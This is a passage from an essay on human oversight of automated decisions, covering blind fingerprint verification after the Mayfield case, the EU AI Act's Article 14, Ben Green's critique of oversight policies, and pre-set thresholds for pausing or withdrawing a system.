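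The FBI then changed its procedures. Examiners have to record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at the candidate's print. In some cases, including ones that depend on a single print, a second examiner does a blind verification, comparing the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

Two experiments support the change. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was the pair wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners on prints whose true source was known. Examiners wrongly matched prints from different people only six times, or 0.1% of the time, and no two of them made the same wrong match. A blind second examiner would therefore have caught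 every such error. Blind verification keeps the first examiner's opinion from influencing the second, but both could still make the same mistake if the prints are very similar. Six errors are too few to rule that out for prints as similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's.

### What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

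Article 14 also requires the system's design to help overseers "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on its output (automation bias), especially when it gives recommendations for people to act on. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

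Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since training about it prevented only some of the errors in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A company could provide a clear explanation, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and still have overseers who approve everything. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking for the results of a seeded-error test as evidence that oversight is effective.

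The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. No one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The Mayfield case shows why the checks need to be separate. If the second person sees the first one's answer, a police force could nominally meet the requirement and still repeat the FBI's mistake.

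### Whether human review is worth keeping

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms are often harmful. In 2022 he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what they require, since people follow bad advice, override good advice and can't reliably tell which is which. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, by creating a false impression that oversight works. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the clerk who approved the decision rather than on the agency that bought the software or the company that sold it.

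Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

The first argument fits most but not all of the experiments. People caught most of the typing mistakes in the greenhouse-gas study, and West Point cadets accepted far less wrong advice than the public did. Whether reviewers can catch errors depends on the reviewers, the errors and the workload, and a seeded-error test can measure it. An agency whose reviewers pass such a test would have the evidence Green's proposal requires.

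Accountability is a reason to keep a person involved even if they catch few errors. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, but a human signature doesn't guarantee this. Utah's agreement waives professional discipline for a physician who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. It still allows patients to sue Doctronic. That seems fairer than punishing a doctor who never saw the case, and it puts responsibility on the company, which can change the software. So accountability can exist without a person approving each decision, as long as the rules specify who is responsible.

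Another argument concerns contestability, meaning that the person affected can challenge a decision and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it. EU data-protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when a solely automated decision affects them seriously. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would see a computer's decision as final, using a US survey experiment about decisions on employment and unemployment. People judged an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same decision, mainly because they thought it more prone to error and less transparent, and they were slightly more likely to say that they would take legal action. This suggests that people can feel able to dispute a decision even if no human approved it, although the cases were imagined and suing takes time and money that many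 people don't have.

Review on appeal may also work better than routine approval. Someone who appeals can supply facts the system didn't have, such as a missing wage slip, and the reviewer has a reason to look closely. A clerk who approves 300 decisions a day has neither advantage. But people only appeal when they know something is wrong. A man whose triage app wrongly classifies his chest pain as non-urgent has no reason to appeal, and may die before anyone notices the error. Such errors need a check before the decision takes effect, and it must be one that people have shown they can do.

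Green is right that an untested human check should not count as a reason to approve a system. Accountability and appeal are good reasons to keep people in the process, but they don't make an approval rate evidence of safety.

### Choosing the evidence and the stopping rule

The people who approve a system should decide before its release what would make them withdraw it, because afterwards there will be customers, sunk costs and a temptation to explain each error away. Utah can cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but there is no published threshold at which it must do so.

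Suppose a state will tolerate one serious error per 1,000 renewals, and physicians review 1,000 renewals and notice every error. If the state pauses the system after three serious errors, it will pause a system with exactly the tolerated error rate about 8% of the time, and a system with five times that rate about 88% of the time. Waiting for a fourth error reduces these chances to about 2% and 73%. The better threshold depends on what patients lose during a pause. If an error causes irreversible harm, one confirmed case is usually reason enough to pause the system and find the cause.

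The table applies this approach to typical uses. The people in charge would have to fill in the actual thresholds.

| Proposed use | Is agreement enough to approve it? | Other evidence needed | What should trigger withdrawal or a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting survey answers or documents, where mistakes are cheap and easy to correct | Yes, if experts judged the cases independently and the results are separate for each category | Occasional expert checks of cases where everyone agreed | Agreement on a fresh random sample falls below the agreed level |
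| Choosing a tone or format that users find acceptable | Yes, if the raters represent the users | Complaints from groups that the survey may have missed | A group of users consistently rejects the result |
| Advising a doctor on treatment or urgency | No | Patient outcomes, and a comparison of doctors with and without the advice | Doctors make more serious errors with the advice than without it |
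| Asking a person to approve an AI agent's commands | No | Seeded errors of each serious kind, and the rate at which people reject harmless commands | Reviewers miss more than the agreed share; the agent then loses access to anything it could seriously damage |
| Renewing prescriptions without prior review | No | Staged release, with enough cases for each type of drug, seeded errors and active follow-up of patients | Serious errors reach the agreed number, or the developer changes the system; affected drugs return to full review |
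| Acting on a computer's identification of a suspect | No | Blind verification, tests with very similar wrong candidates, and evidence unrelated to the match | One confirmed false identification, or an unexplained disagreement between examiners |
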